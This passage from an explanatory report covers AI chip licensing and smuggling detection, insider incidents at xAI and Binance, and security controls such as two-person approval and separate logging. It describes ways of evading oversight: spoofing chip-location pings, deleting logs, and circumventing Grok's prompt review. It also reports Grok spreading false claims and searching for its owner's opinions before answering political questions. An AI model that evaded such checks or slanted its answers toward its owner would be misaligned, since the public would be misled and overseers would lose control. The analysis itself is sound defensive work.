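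NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, publicly rejected kill switches in August 2025, arguing that hackers and hostile states could exploit them. The licensing proposals accept part of this argument, so they deal at length with the theft and destruction of keys. But chipmakers have restricted their own products before. NVIDIA limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips in 2021, and Intel has sold processors with features that stay locked until the customer pays. These examples show that customers will sometimes accept a lock controlled by the manufacturer, but a hospital in Brazil might not accept one controlled from Washington.

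Ansari quotes a warning from the policy researcher Lennart Heim and two colleagues that intrusive controls on computing could infringe civil liberties and entrench inequalities of power. Ansari adds that countries that import chips will resist giving a few producing states the power to switch them off. The IAEA has no comparable power to shut down a reactor remotely.

The FlexHEG paper replies that the locks would go only on specialised AI chips, not on personal devices. It also argues that governments would adopt the scheme only if they thought AI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that they would then impose oversight even without the locks, probably of a more intrusive kind. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a frightened government could demand both the locks and the intrusive oversight.

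#### The chips already sold

Millions of AI chips have no licence check. Petrie proposed adding one through a firmware update and requiring the update for warranty coverage or for permission to buy more chips. An owner with something to hide could refuse the update and keep using the old chips.

Petrie and Aarne expect the problem of existing chips that run without a licence to mostly go away over time, because frontier developers need more and more computing power. They estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced models 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. Redesigning the chips to require a licence would first take one to four years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years, or longer if the growth in computing slows. Old chips would still be good enough for smaller projects, including modifying a finished model, which typically takes less than 1% of the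 computing used to train it.

Governments can require a licence check only because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari expects that leverage to weaken between 2032 and 2036. If work on licensing started now and took eight years, it would finish near the end of 2034, when the leverage may already be weakening. New training methods that spread the work over distant sites threaten licensing less than they threaten rules about large clusters, because every chip would need a licence wherever it was.

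#### Would states stay in?

A state could leave the agreement by making unlicensed chips, or stay in and cheat. Aarne and Petrie model the decision to cheat with two rival powers. They give the agreement a value of 1 and a lost race a value of 0. Cheating is then unattractive if

V × (1 − c) × w < 1,

where V is the value of winning a race to advanced AI, c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and w is the cheat's chance of winning it. With V = 1.5 and w = 75%, cheating does not pay if c is above about 11%. The figures are illustrative, and a government that valued victory at three times the agreement would cheat unless it put the risk of catastrophe above 55%.

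They also concluded from the model that their own locks have a drawback. If a state's chips enforce the limits and it discovers another state cheating, it has to get round its own locks before it can abandon the limits. Meanwhile, the cheating state, which has already got round its locks, extends its lead. If the chips only proved how they had been used, the state could abandon the limits the same day.

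## Finding smuggled AI chips

Since October 2022, the United States has required exporters to get a licence from the Commerce Department before sending the most advanced AI chips to China. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rule. No AI chip on sale needs outside authorisation to keep working, so a smuggled chip still works in China, and the rule depends on finding the people who break it. Some legislators now want a technical check on each exported chip's location.

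### The profit and the scale

The government has changed the list of restricted chips several times. The Commerce Department widened it in October 2023, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. In April 2025 the department added the H20, which NVIDIA had designed to comply with the earlier limits, but it removed that restriction in July. By early 2026 the government had also decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200, according to Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

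Scarcity makes smuggling profitable. In one deal on Epoch's list, a broker sold about 2,000 chips for $103 million when the manufacturer's price was about $50 million, which left $53 million to cover the smugglers' costs and profit. In another, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million. Epoch's central guess is that journalists and authorities detect a quarter of the computing power that smugglers divert. At that rate, even if every detection led to a fine, the fine would have to exceed $212 million to outweigh the $53 million from the first deal. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, so dealers there face little legal risk at home.

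*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025, enough to build one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Epoch's median estimate for the same two years is 466,000, but its 90% range is 211,000 to 1.09 million.

Epoch estimated the total in two ways. The first adds up known allegations of diversion, discounts those that may be false, and scales up the result to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each probably sells. The first method gives computing power equivalent to 530,000 H100 chips, and the second gives 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

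The two methods agree, but this is only mildly reassuring because each depends on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. If half of all smuggling is hidden, the true total is twice the known one, and if 90% is hidden, it is ten times as large. Two allegations also account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips on Epoch's list of diversions. One concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, although NVIDIA counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. The other is the Super Micro case, which has led to a guilty plea.

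NVIDIA long denied that its AI chips were being smuggled. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he "regretfully" did believe smuggling was happening, according to ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

### The Super Micro servers

Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, builds servers around NVIDIA's chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, and two others, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The scheme began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026).

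Prosecutors allege that the men used a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls "Company-1", as a front. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* explains that Liaw and Chang told Company-1's executives which servers to order from Super Micro. The servers were officially for a customer outside China, but according to passages of the indictment that Epoch quotes, Company-1 could not have stored or used so many machines, and brokers sent most of them on to China.

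The alleged conspirators also prepared for inspections. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* cites false documents and "staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors". *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that investigators obtained surveillance footage that allegedly shows Sun and another man transferring serial-number labels to the dummies. Checking serial numbers relies on each label still being on its original machine.

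The $2.5 billion figure is the value of Company-1's purchases. Epoch notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, all in April and May 2025, though it alleges that most of the others went there too.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. The export charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Liaw denies the charges, and Patel reports that the court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Super Micro is not a defendant and said it had cooperated with investigators, according to Singh, Freifeld and Nellis in Reuters. The company had broken export rules before, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

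The case shows that investigators can uncover a large scheme, but nearly two and a half years passed between its alleged start and the charges. BIS had blocked Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 well before the indictment became public, but many of the servers had already shipped by then.

Other cases have involved smaller quantities. In a second prosecution from March 2026, the Justice Department accused three people of trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips and send them to China through Thailand (*Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*). In all, indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten schemes.

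### How a ping locates a chip

*Ping-based location* replaces the label on the box with a signal from the chip. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so the chip can be no farther away than

d = 200 × t / 2,

where t is the round trip in milliseconds and d is in kilometres. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

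If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that rules out China, whose nearest territory is nearly 1,900 kilometres away. If it is in Hanoi, the chip could still be in Guangzhou, about 800 kilometres away. Countries that border China therefore need servers close to the data centres. (Radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the limit that nobody could beat by any route is 1,500 kilometres for a 10-millisecond reply.)

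The reply time sets a maximum distance to the chip but no minimum. Cables wind and network equipment adds delays, so a chip usually seems farther away than it is, even without tampering. An owner can slow the reply further but cannot make it arrive sooner than light would allow. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports critics' claims that smugglers could fool the check with proxies or artificial delays. A delay could raise a false alarm about a legal chip, but it could not make a chip in China seem to be in Malaysia. A proxy, a computer that answers for the chip, could do that only if it could also prove that it was the chip.

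That proof depends on a secret key stored in the chip, which signs each reply. If someone extracts the key, a computer in Malaysia can answer for a chip in Shenzhen, and the timing will look right. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access may be able to extract the key. Researchers have already broken the attestation of some commercial servers this way. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by measurable characteristics of its hardware instead of a key. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

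A ping also cannot show who is using the chip. A company in China can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, and a location check will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. Being able to rent also gives the company less reason to smuggle chips. Epoch noted in April 2026 that US rules generally allowed such rentals, subject to some restrictions on users and purposes.

Chips don't respond to pings while they are in a crate, so pings provide little information about them during shipping and storage, as Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Smugglers typically divert chips in transit, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. US authorities have monitored this stage by secretly putting tracking devices into shipments they considered risky, according to Reuters findings recounted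 in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

### The CSET study

In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ways of locating exported chips. Feldgoise explained the results in Tavenner's interview.

They looked at five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. The three forms of geolocation were GPS, inferring a chip's position from the networks it connects to, and the ping.

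A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Other work suggests why. GPS signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls, according to Transformer. Avellar warns that a data centre could stage a video inspection or generate the video with AI.

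The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that passed, physical inspections and pings. For each scenario, they modelled what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more chips per dollar than pings.

Outside estimates of the cost of pings make this plausible. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, estimated in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that the software would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 trusted servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. An inspector, by contrast, has to travel to each site and can visit only one at a time.

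A simulation can compare costs but can't show how smugglers would react. Feldgoise said that pings have "serious limitations" and that no one can know how much smuggling they would deter. He expects them to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to end it. The researchers recommend that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria. They consider physical inspections a useful supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results, but the dummy servers showed that even these are secure only if inspectors check more than the label.

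### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress from both parties introduced in May 2025, would require companies to equip exported AI chips with a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, lists Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster as the bill's leaders in the House and Republican Tom Cotton as its sponsor in the Senate.

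| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| May 2025 | The first version gives the government 180 days to require location checks |
| July 2025 | A draft lists inspections, company certifications and pings as options |
| August 2025 | An amendment extends the deadline to one year |
| March 2026 | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approves a version with the one-year deadline |
| June 2026 | A new amendment makes a rule on reporting suspicious results optional |
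| July 2026 | Senators plan to add the Act to the annual defence bill |
| 8 December 2026 | A House Republican releases a defence bill with chip-tracking requirements |

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) includes three different options. The first is "periodic" on-site inspections. The second lets a US company certify that it can account for all its chips, but only if it keeps continuous and secure control of them. This might suit an American cloud company with its own data centre in Malaysia, though the government would be relying on a company that wants to keep its export permission. The third is the ping, and the Commerce Department could also approve other mechanisms.

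Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic inspections need not be random, so a site owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. Rehman, who has no legal training, also points out that the March version of the Act makes it optional to record every exported chip's location and user. Pings depend on these records too, because a reply from Malaysia is suspicious only if somebody knows that the chip should be in Japan.

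The changes to the reporting rule could matter more than the choice of method. The March version would have required companies to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for repairs, they still could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries. The June amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), says only that the government's final rule "may" include this duty. Without it, an exporter could notice that a customer's chips had stopped responding and not tell BIS. Exporters have a reason to stay quiet, since the customer may be about to order more.

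*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the defence bill of December 2026 would require businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it within days. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would also ban exports of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Licensing remote access would cover customers that a ping cannot detect, but cloud companies would have to find out who those customers are.

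If the one-year deadline survives and the bill becomes law in December 2026, the tracking requirement might not apply until December 2027.

### Is tracking unworkable?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA's representatives had privately reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

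Foster sponsors the Act, so his account is not neutral, but other evidence supports it. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Transformer reports that researchers have also demonstrated ping-based location on NVIDIA's H100. Neither example shows that the method works against an owner who is trying to defeat it. Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip.

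Other critics doubt that location is worth knowing. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. He also predicts that smugglers would route pings through proxies or switch them off, while honest companies paid for the system and dealt with false alarms. Hoefer is right that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it remotely. His point about proxies is weaker, because a proxy needs the chip's key to answer convincingly. A smuggler can switch off the reply, but investigators would have good reason to visit a new company if a few thousand chips all stopped replying after being delivered to it.

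Chips may also fail to respond for innocent reasons. CSIS notes that some data centres are disconnected from the internet for security, and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. If companies tracked a million chips and 1% were off on the day of a check, 10,000 would not respond. Repeating the check would clear many of them, and inspectors could visit isolated sites instead, but someone would still have to investigate the rest.

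A harder objection to answer is the commercial one, that foreign customers may distrust a chip that reports its location to a server approved by the US government. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including remote tracking and disabling. NVIDIA denied that the chip had any backdoor. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the law, replies that the law's text rules out requiring a kill switch or a device that disables the chip outside a permitted area. A ping reveals only a rough distance and doesn't expose the data on the chip. Customers might accept all this and still worry that a later law would require more, and Foster's plan for operating licences gives them some reason to.

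### From a lead to a penalty

If 2,000 chips in Malaysia stop responding, BIS first has to learn of it from the exporter or its own checks. Somebody then has to ask the customer for an explanation and, if it is unconvincing, visit the site. If the chips are gone, investigators have to find out who moved them and who knew, often by getting information from companies in several countries. Prosecutors then need evidence strong enough for court and a defendant they can arrest. Avellar likewise writes that all the methods in her report can detect violations but cannot enforce the rules without investigations and penalties.

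BIS has little capacity for this work. Avellar describes its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau in the 2027 financial year, which she says would not fully close the gap. The servers in the Super Micro case alone were worth more than five times that, and BIS also polices exports of many other goods with both civilian and military uses. CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) also points to staff shortages at the bureau.

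The staff shortage is a reason to use pings, since they could help investigators decide where to look, but it also limits what pings can achieve. If BIS can follow up only 100 leads a year, a system that produces 1,000 doesn't increase the number of cases tenfold, although it may help the bureau choose better ones.

The bureau's sources of information already include overseas checks, trade records, intelligence, industry tips and companies' own disclosures. CSIS recommends posting more investigators to smuggling stopovers such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. Avellar would reserve physical inspections for risky exports and suspicious pings, because inspections are labour-intensive. She also raises the possibility of using officially accredited private auditors, though no such system exists yet. They would add staff without adding to the government's payroll, but auditors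 can also miss problems, as two did with eMudhra's weak keys.

American courts can do little to a buyer in China, so the threat of prison falls mainly on people in the United States or in countries that cooperate with it. BIS can act faster by blocking further shipments to a suspicious customer, as it did with Company-1. This is like a browser expelling a certificate authority, except that a smuggler can replace a blocked company more easily. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that the shell companies behind such deals disappear after shipping the chips, and a broker can place the next order under another name. Avellar therefore recommends that exporters check who owns a new customer before selling to it.

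## Staff access at xAI and Binance

Employers check people before giving them access to their systems, much as an exporter can check who owns a company before shipping chips to it. Afterwards, those systems generally treat any instruction from the employee's account as legitimate. In May 2025, somebody with such access changed what Grok, xAI's chatbot, told the public. In October 2026, thieves used the accounts of engineers at Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, to take about $6.3 billion without having to break any cryptography.

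The Binance thieves did not work for the company, but they count as insiders here because they used its employees' credentials.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Grok answers questions in its own app and replies to posts on X, the social network of xAI's founder, Elon Musk. Like other chatbots, it works from a *system prompt*, instructions that xAI puts at the start of every conversation. Adding one sentence to the prompt can change millions of answers without retraining the model.

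In February 2025 Grok briefly left out unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, said that an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that mentioned either man spreading misinformation. *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* reports that he also said xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports that xAI described the employee as a former OpenAI employee. That doesn't explain why one person could make the change alone.

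The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim popular on the far right. The replies stopped after a few hours. Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, and xAI blamed the same change, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

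xAI already had a review process for prompt changes. Its statement, which appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, admitted that somebody had "circumvented" it. The company did not name the person, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* points out. Nor did it explain how anyone had obtained such extensive access or why nobody noticed at first, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Other employees therefore learned that xAI disapproved of the change, but the public could not tell whether the person responsible had suffered any penalty.

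xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, along with a list of changes. It also promised extra checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers its automated systems had missed. Only the extra checks could stop an employee beforehand. The other measures help people to notice a bad prompt once Grok is using it, much as a public log helps a website's owner to notice a false certificate.

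### Did publication constrain xAI?

The first serious test came within two months. In early July 2025, xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Because the prompt was public, journalists could point to the new line and see when xAI deleted it. But when xAI apologised on 12 July, it blamed a different set of instructions, which a software update had brought back into use for 16 hours. If that explanation is right, people who studied the published line were examining the wrong instructions.

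A few days after the Hitler posts, the programmer Simon Willison and others found that the newest version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested political subjects. Willison found nothing in the prompt that told it to. xAI said the model had identified xAI as its maker and inferred that it should look up the company's views. xAI had promised to publish only the prompt, but a model's behaviour also depends on its training.

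The worst episode began in late December 2025, when people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and of children. *Ars Technica* reported in January 2026 that xAI, in its safety instructions, told Grok to assume good intent in ambiguous cases and not to treat the word "girl" as necessarily meaning a child. The instructions were public before the scandal, but that had not led xAI to change them.

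Governments had more effect. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation, and so did California's attorney general. Within days, X restricted the editing of images of real people. The European Commission began proceedings later that month. Paris prosecutors, who had already added Holocaust denial by Grok to an investigation of X, searched the company's French offices in February. The timing suggests that X responded to the threat of losing markets and paying fines, though bad publicity and pressure from advertisers may also have contributed.

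Publishing its prompts seems to have given critics better evidence without limiting xAI very much. It could do more if outsiders could confirm that the published prompt was the one in use. Apple's attestation lets a phone check a server's software, but readers of xAI's GitHub page have to take the company's word. Verification still wouldn't stop xAI from writing a bad prompt. The review that xAI promised in May could stop an employee from changing the prompt on their own, but the "politically incorrect" line in July was the company's own published policy.

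### Five months inside Binance

Binance published its first incident report on 3 November 2026, five days after the theft. Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* (2026) reports that the findings are preliminary and will go to independent reviewers, and that Binance is withholding some technical details so that other criminals cannot use them. The account is Binance's own, and as the victim it has an interest in stressing how sophisticated the thieves were.

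*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the report at length. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets, which hold the keys that control cryptocurrency, downloaded software that the attackers had tampered with. Binance detected the problem, replaced his computer and changed his credentials. That response seems to have worked as intended, but the attackers had already learned what work he did and who his colleagues were.

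In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, through a real recruitment site. He went through several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive of a company that did not exist (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). The interviewers then gave him a test assignment containing malware, and he opened it on his work computer.

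On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet engineers. Binance has not said publicly what the tool could normally do, but it evidently let someone at one engineer's computer reach computers with much more sensitive access. The attack did not involve an AI system acting against its owner. An internal assistant that can reach many machines is useful to both staff and thieves, so its permissions need as much scrutiny as those of a senior administrator.

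Nine days later, the attackers logged on to one wallet engineer's computer and used credentials stolen from the other. They spent up to two hours and forty minutes preparing. At 20:05 UTC, Binance's wallets began sending them money, and within four minutes five wallets had sent 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP.

Binance knew that it was a target. It said that it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks earlier in the year, and Binance's *The Human Firewall* describes false recruitment and the theft of staff credentials as threats that its security team works against. A good record against individual attempts is less reassuring than it sounds. If a company stops 98% of attacks and faces 58 in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is

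1 − 0.98⁵⁸ ≈ 69%.

The 98% is illustrative, but the calculation shows why a company needs controls that still work after somebody has taken over an employee's computer.

### Whoever directs the key controls what it signs

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published a few hours after the theft, stated that the company had found no evidence of a leaked private key. The thieves didn't need a copy of a key because they had gained control of software that could send requests to Binance's signing service, which signed the transactions with Binance's genuine keys. The networks that record cryptocurrency payments accepted the signatures because they were valid.

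A signing service keeps a key where staff cannot copy it. Someone with a copy could go on using it from anywhere after losing access to the company's systems. But somebody still has to decide which requests the service should sign, and Binance's service evidently accepted requests that came through the right channel with the right credentials. A regulator that licensed AI chips would face the same problem. An intruder who controlled the computer that sent in the applications could get a licence signed for a forbidden training run, even if the regulator's key sat in the best hardware available.

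A signature can also remain effective after the intruder loses access. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that suspending withdrawals could not stop every transfer. Binance also had to revoke permissions its own keys had signed, and it had no ready procedure for doing so. The last unauthorised transfer was at 23:56 UTC, nearly four hours after the first.

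### Freezing what was left

Binance recovered some control over the money because other companies could intervene. Tether and Circle issue *stablecoins*, digital tokens whose price tracks an ordinary currency, and both can block tokens at a particular address. Huamani (2026) reported in *Binance flags 'potential security issue,' says approximately $6.3 billion impacted* that Tether froze more than $1.5 billion and that Circle, in coordination with law enforcement, froze more than $800 million. Both acted within an hour of the alarm, according to Chowdhary (2026) in *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour*.

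By 3 November, about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the loss, had been frozen or intercepted. (Binance had first estimated about $3 billion.) Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, calculated the day after the theft that the attackers held another $3.33 billion in assets that nobody can freeze, including Bitcoin, which has no issuer. The amount saved therefore depended heavily on which assets the thieves had taken. Freezing a token doesn't return it, but it stops the thief from spending it while the issuer, the courts and Binance settle who gets the money.

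The issuers' power to freeze tokens is a technical control held by an outside party, like the proposed off-switches for AI chips. It has the same drawback, because a company that can block a thief's tokens within an hour can also block an innocent customer's. This is often why people prefer bitcoin, and they accept that nobody can help them after a theft.

*Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Binance promised to cover all customer losses and set aside more than $6.34 billion to do so. That moved the loss from customers to the company, which had chosen the security arrangements and could improve them. Customers still had to wait for their money. *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Binance announced the return of withdrawals on 26 November, four weeks after the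 theft.

xAI had nothing comparable to freeze. It could restore the old prompt within hours, but people had already read the answers and passed on screenshots of them. For harm of that kind, a company has to rely almost entirely on prevention.

### Four controls and what each could have stopped

| Control | Grok's prompt changes | Binance theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-person approval | Probably, if software enforced it | Only with an approver the thieves had not compromised |
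| Limits on what a key may sign | Unlikely | Most of the loss |
| Delay | Probably, if someone read the waiting text | Most of the loss, if someone checked the waiting transfers |
| Separate logging | No | Not by itself |

#### Two-person approval

Under *two-person approval*, one employee proposes an action and another has to agree before it takes effect. xAI's experience in May shows that a company can have this rule without a technical guarantee behind it. xAI could add a guarantee by making the system that releases prompts reject any text without a second person's signature. The system's administrator should not be able to remove this check alone.

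A reviewer would almost certainly have rejected the May change, but might have approved the February one if they shared the first employee's view of Musk's critics.

Binance also had approval procedures for outgoing funds, and Deutscher reports that the thieves bypassed them. A second approval might not have helped if it came from the same team, because the thieves controlled two wallet engineers' machines. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over any one engineer's computer in a year. If the two computers are independent, the chance of getting both is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or one in 400. If one internal tool has access to both, the chance is close to 5% again. The second approver therefore needs a separate device that ordinary company tools cannot control and that displays what the key is about to sign. An exchange pays customers day and night, so people can't check every withdrawal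 and would have to concentrate on large payments and changes to the signing software.

#### Limits on the key

A signing service can refuse some requests no matter who sends them. It might cap the amount withdrawn per hour, pay large sums only to approved addresses, or reject any instruction that would transfer control of a wallet to someone else. If Binance's service had enforced a cap of $100 million an hour across all its wallets, the thieves could have taken at most about $400 million between 20:05 and 23:56, just over a sixteenth of what they took.

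The cap would have to cover every kind of instruction, since granting permission to empty a wallet later can lose as much money as making a payment now. It would also have to be impossible to override with the credentials that the thieves stole. It would annoy honest customers, who might try to withdraw more than $100 million in an hour during a market panic. Binance would therefore want a way to raise the cap, and criminals would then look for whoever could raise it.

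Limits work better for money than for language because a program can compare two sums but cannot reliably recognise every slanted instruction. xAI might have caught the May change by asking Grok a set of ordinary questions before releasing the new prompt, since the change affected many unrelated answers. A general test could easily have missed the February change, which showed up only when people asked about a narrow subject.

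#### Delays

A delay gives other people time to object. After thieves took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lender, the company introduced a mandatory 72-hour wait for changes to its software contracts or their ownership, according to CryptoPotato's *Radiant Capital Releases Post-Mortem Analysis of $50M Attack*. It also changed its rules on how many people must sign.

The whole Binance theft took less than six hours, so even a six-hour wait on large transfers could have given the exchange time to stop it, as long as the wait also covered instructions that change who controls a wallet. Binance received an internal alert about large transfers and began investigating while money was still leaving, so with a wait in place it could have cancelled the transfers. A delay would inconvenience customers who have a good reason to move a large sum quickly, and the exchange may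 lose them to a rival. An exchange might therefore apply the delay only to new addresses or unusually large amounts.

xAI could publish each new Grok prompt a day before using it. Users quickly noticed both bad changes from Grok's answers, and some would probably read the prompts if they were published in advance. xAI would need an exception for urgent repairs, but it could limit the exception to restoring an earlier approved version, which would have been enough to undo the change in May.

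#### Separate logging

According to Deutscher, the thieves' software deleted the tools they had installed and the activity logs those tools had generated, which made Binance's investigation harder. The usual remedy is to send each entry immediately to an append-only log run by different staff. For example, a bank's security team might keep the log of what its payments team does.

Such a log would not have blocked any transfers, but it might have warned Binance, because the attackers had access to the two wallet engineers' machines for nine days before the theft. A monitor can look for sudden changes in how an engineer's account is used, but somebody must then judge whether the engineer is just doing a new task. xAI probably had enough records to identify its employee, since it said it had investigated the May change thoroughly. A separate log would have mattered more if the employee had been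 able to erase those records.

Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that developers' computers are hard to lock down without getting in the way of their work. It therefore makes sense to assume that some laptops will be compromised and to put the strictest controls around the few services that can do irreversible damage. Binance has since rebuilt the affected wallet system and the AI tool, and says it has strengthened the risk controls on its wallets. It has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the new controls would stop an attacker with the same access.

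### Prosecuting insiders

The FBI blamed a North Korean group for the Binance theft, and North Korea denied responsibility. American prosecutors are unlikely to arrest people whom that government protects. The engineer who opened the job assignment could be punished, but that would do little to deter the thieves and might lead other employees to hide mistakes instead of reporting them at once. At xAI, an employee who changes Grok's prompt against company policy can be fired, but it is less clear that the change is a crime.

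Criminal law is better suited to insiders who steal for personal gain. Between May 2022 and April 2023 Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while involved with technology companies in China. His job gave him access to the files, so Google's access controls did not stop him, and Google did not uncover the copying until around the end of 2023. Prosecutors charged him with theft of trade secrets in March 2024 and added charges of economic espionage in February 2025. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of each. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to 10. Such penalties may deter an engineer with a career and family in California, particularly one who has read about Ding. But the verdict came more than three and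 a half years after he began copying, and imprisoning him does not take the information back from anyone who has seen the files.

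## The OpenAI and Anthropic contracts with the US military

The US government sided with Google and charged Linwei Ding, but a company that wants to restrain the government itself can't count on that help. In early 2026, two AI developers tried to keep the US military from using their models for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons. Anthropic relied mostly on its contract, and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declared the company a risk to national security. OpenAI accepted a contract that allows all lawful uses but kept technical control over how its models run.

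### From "any lawful use" to a blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the military's version, Claude Gov, came with a looser usage policy than the commercial version. That policy allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

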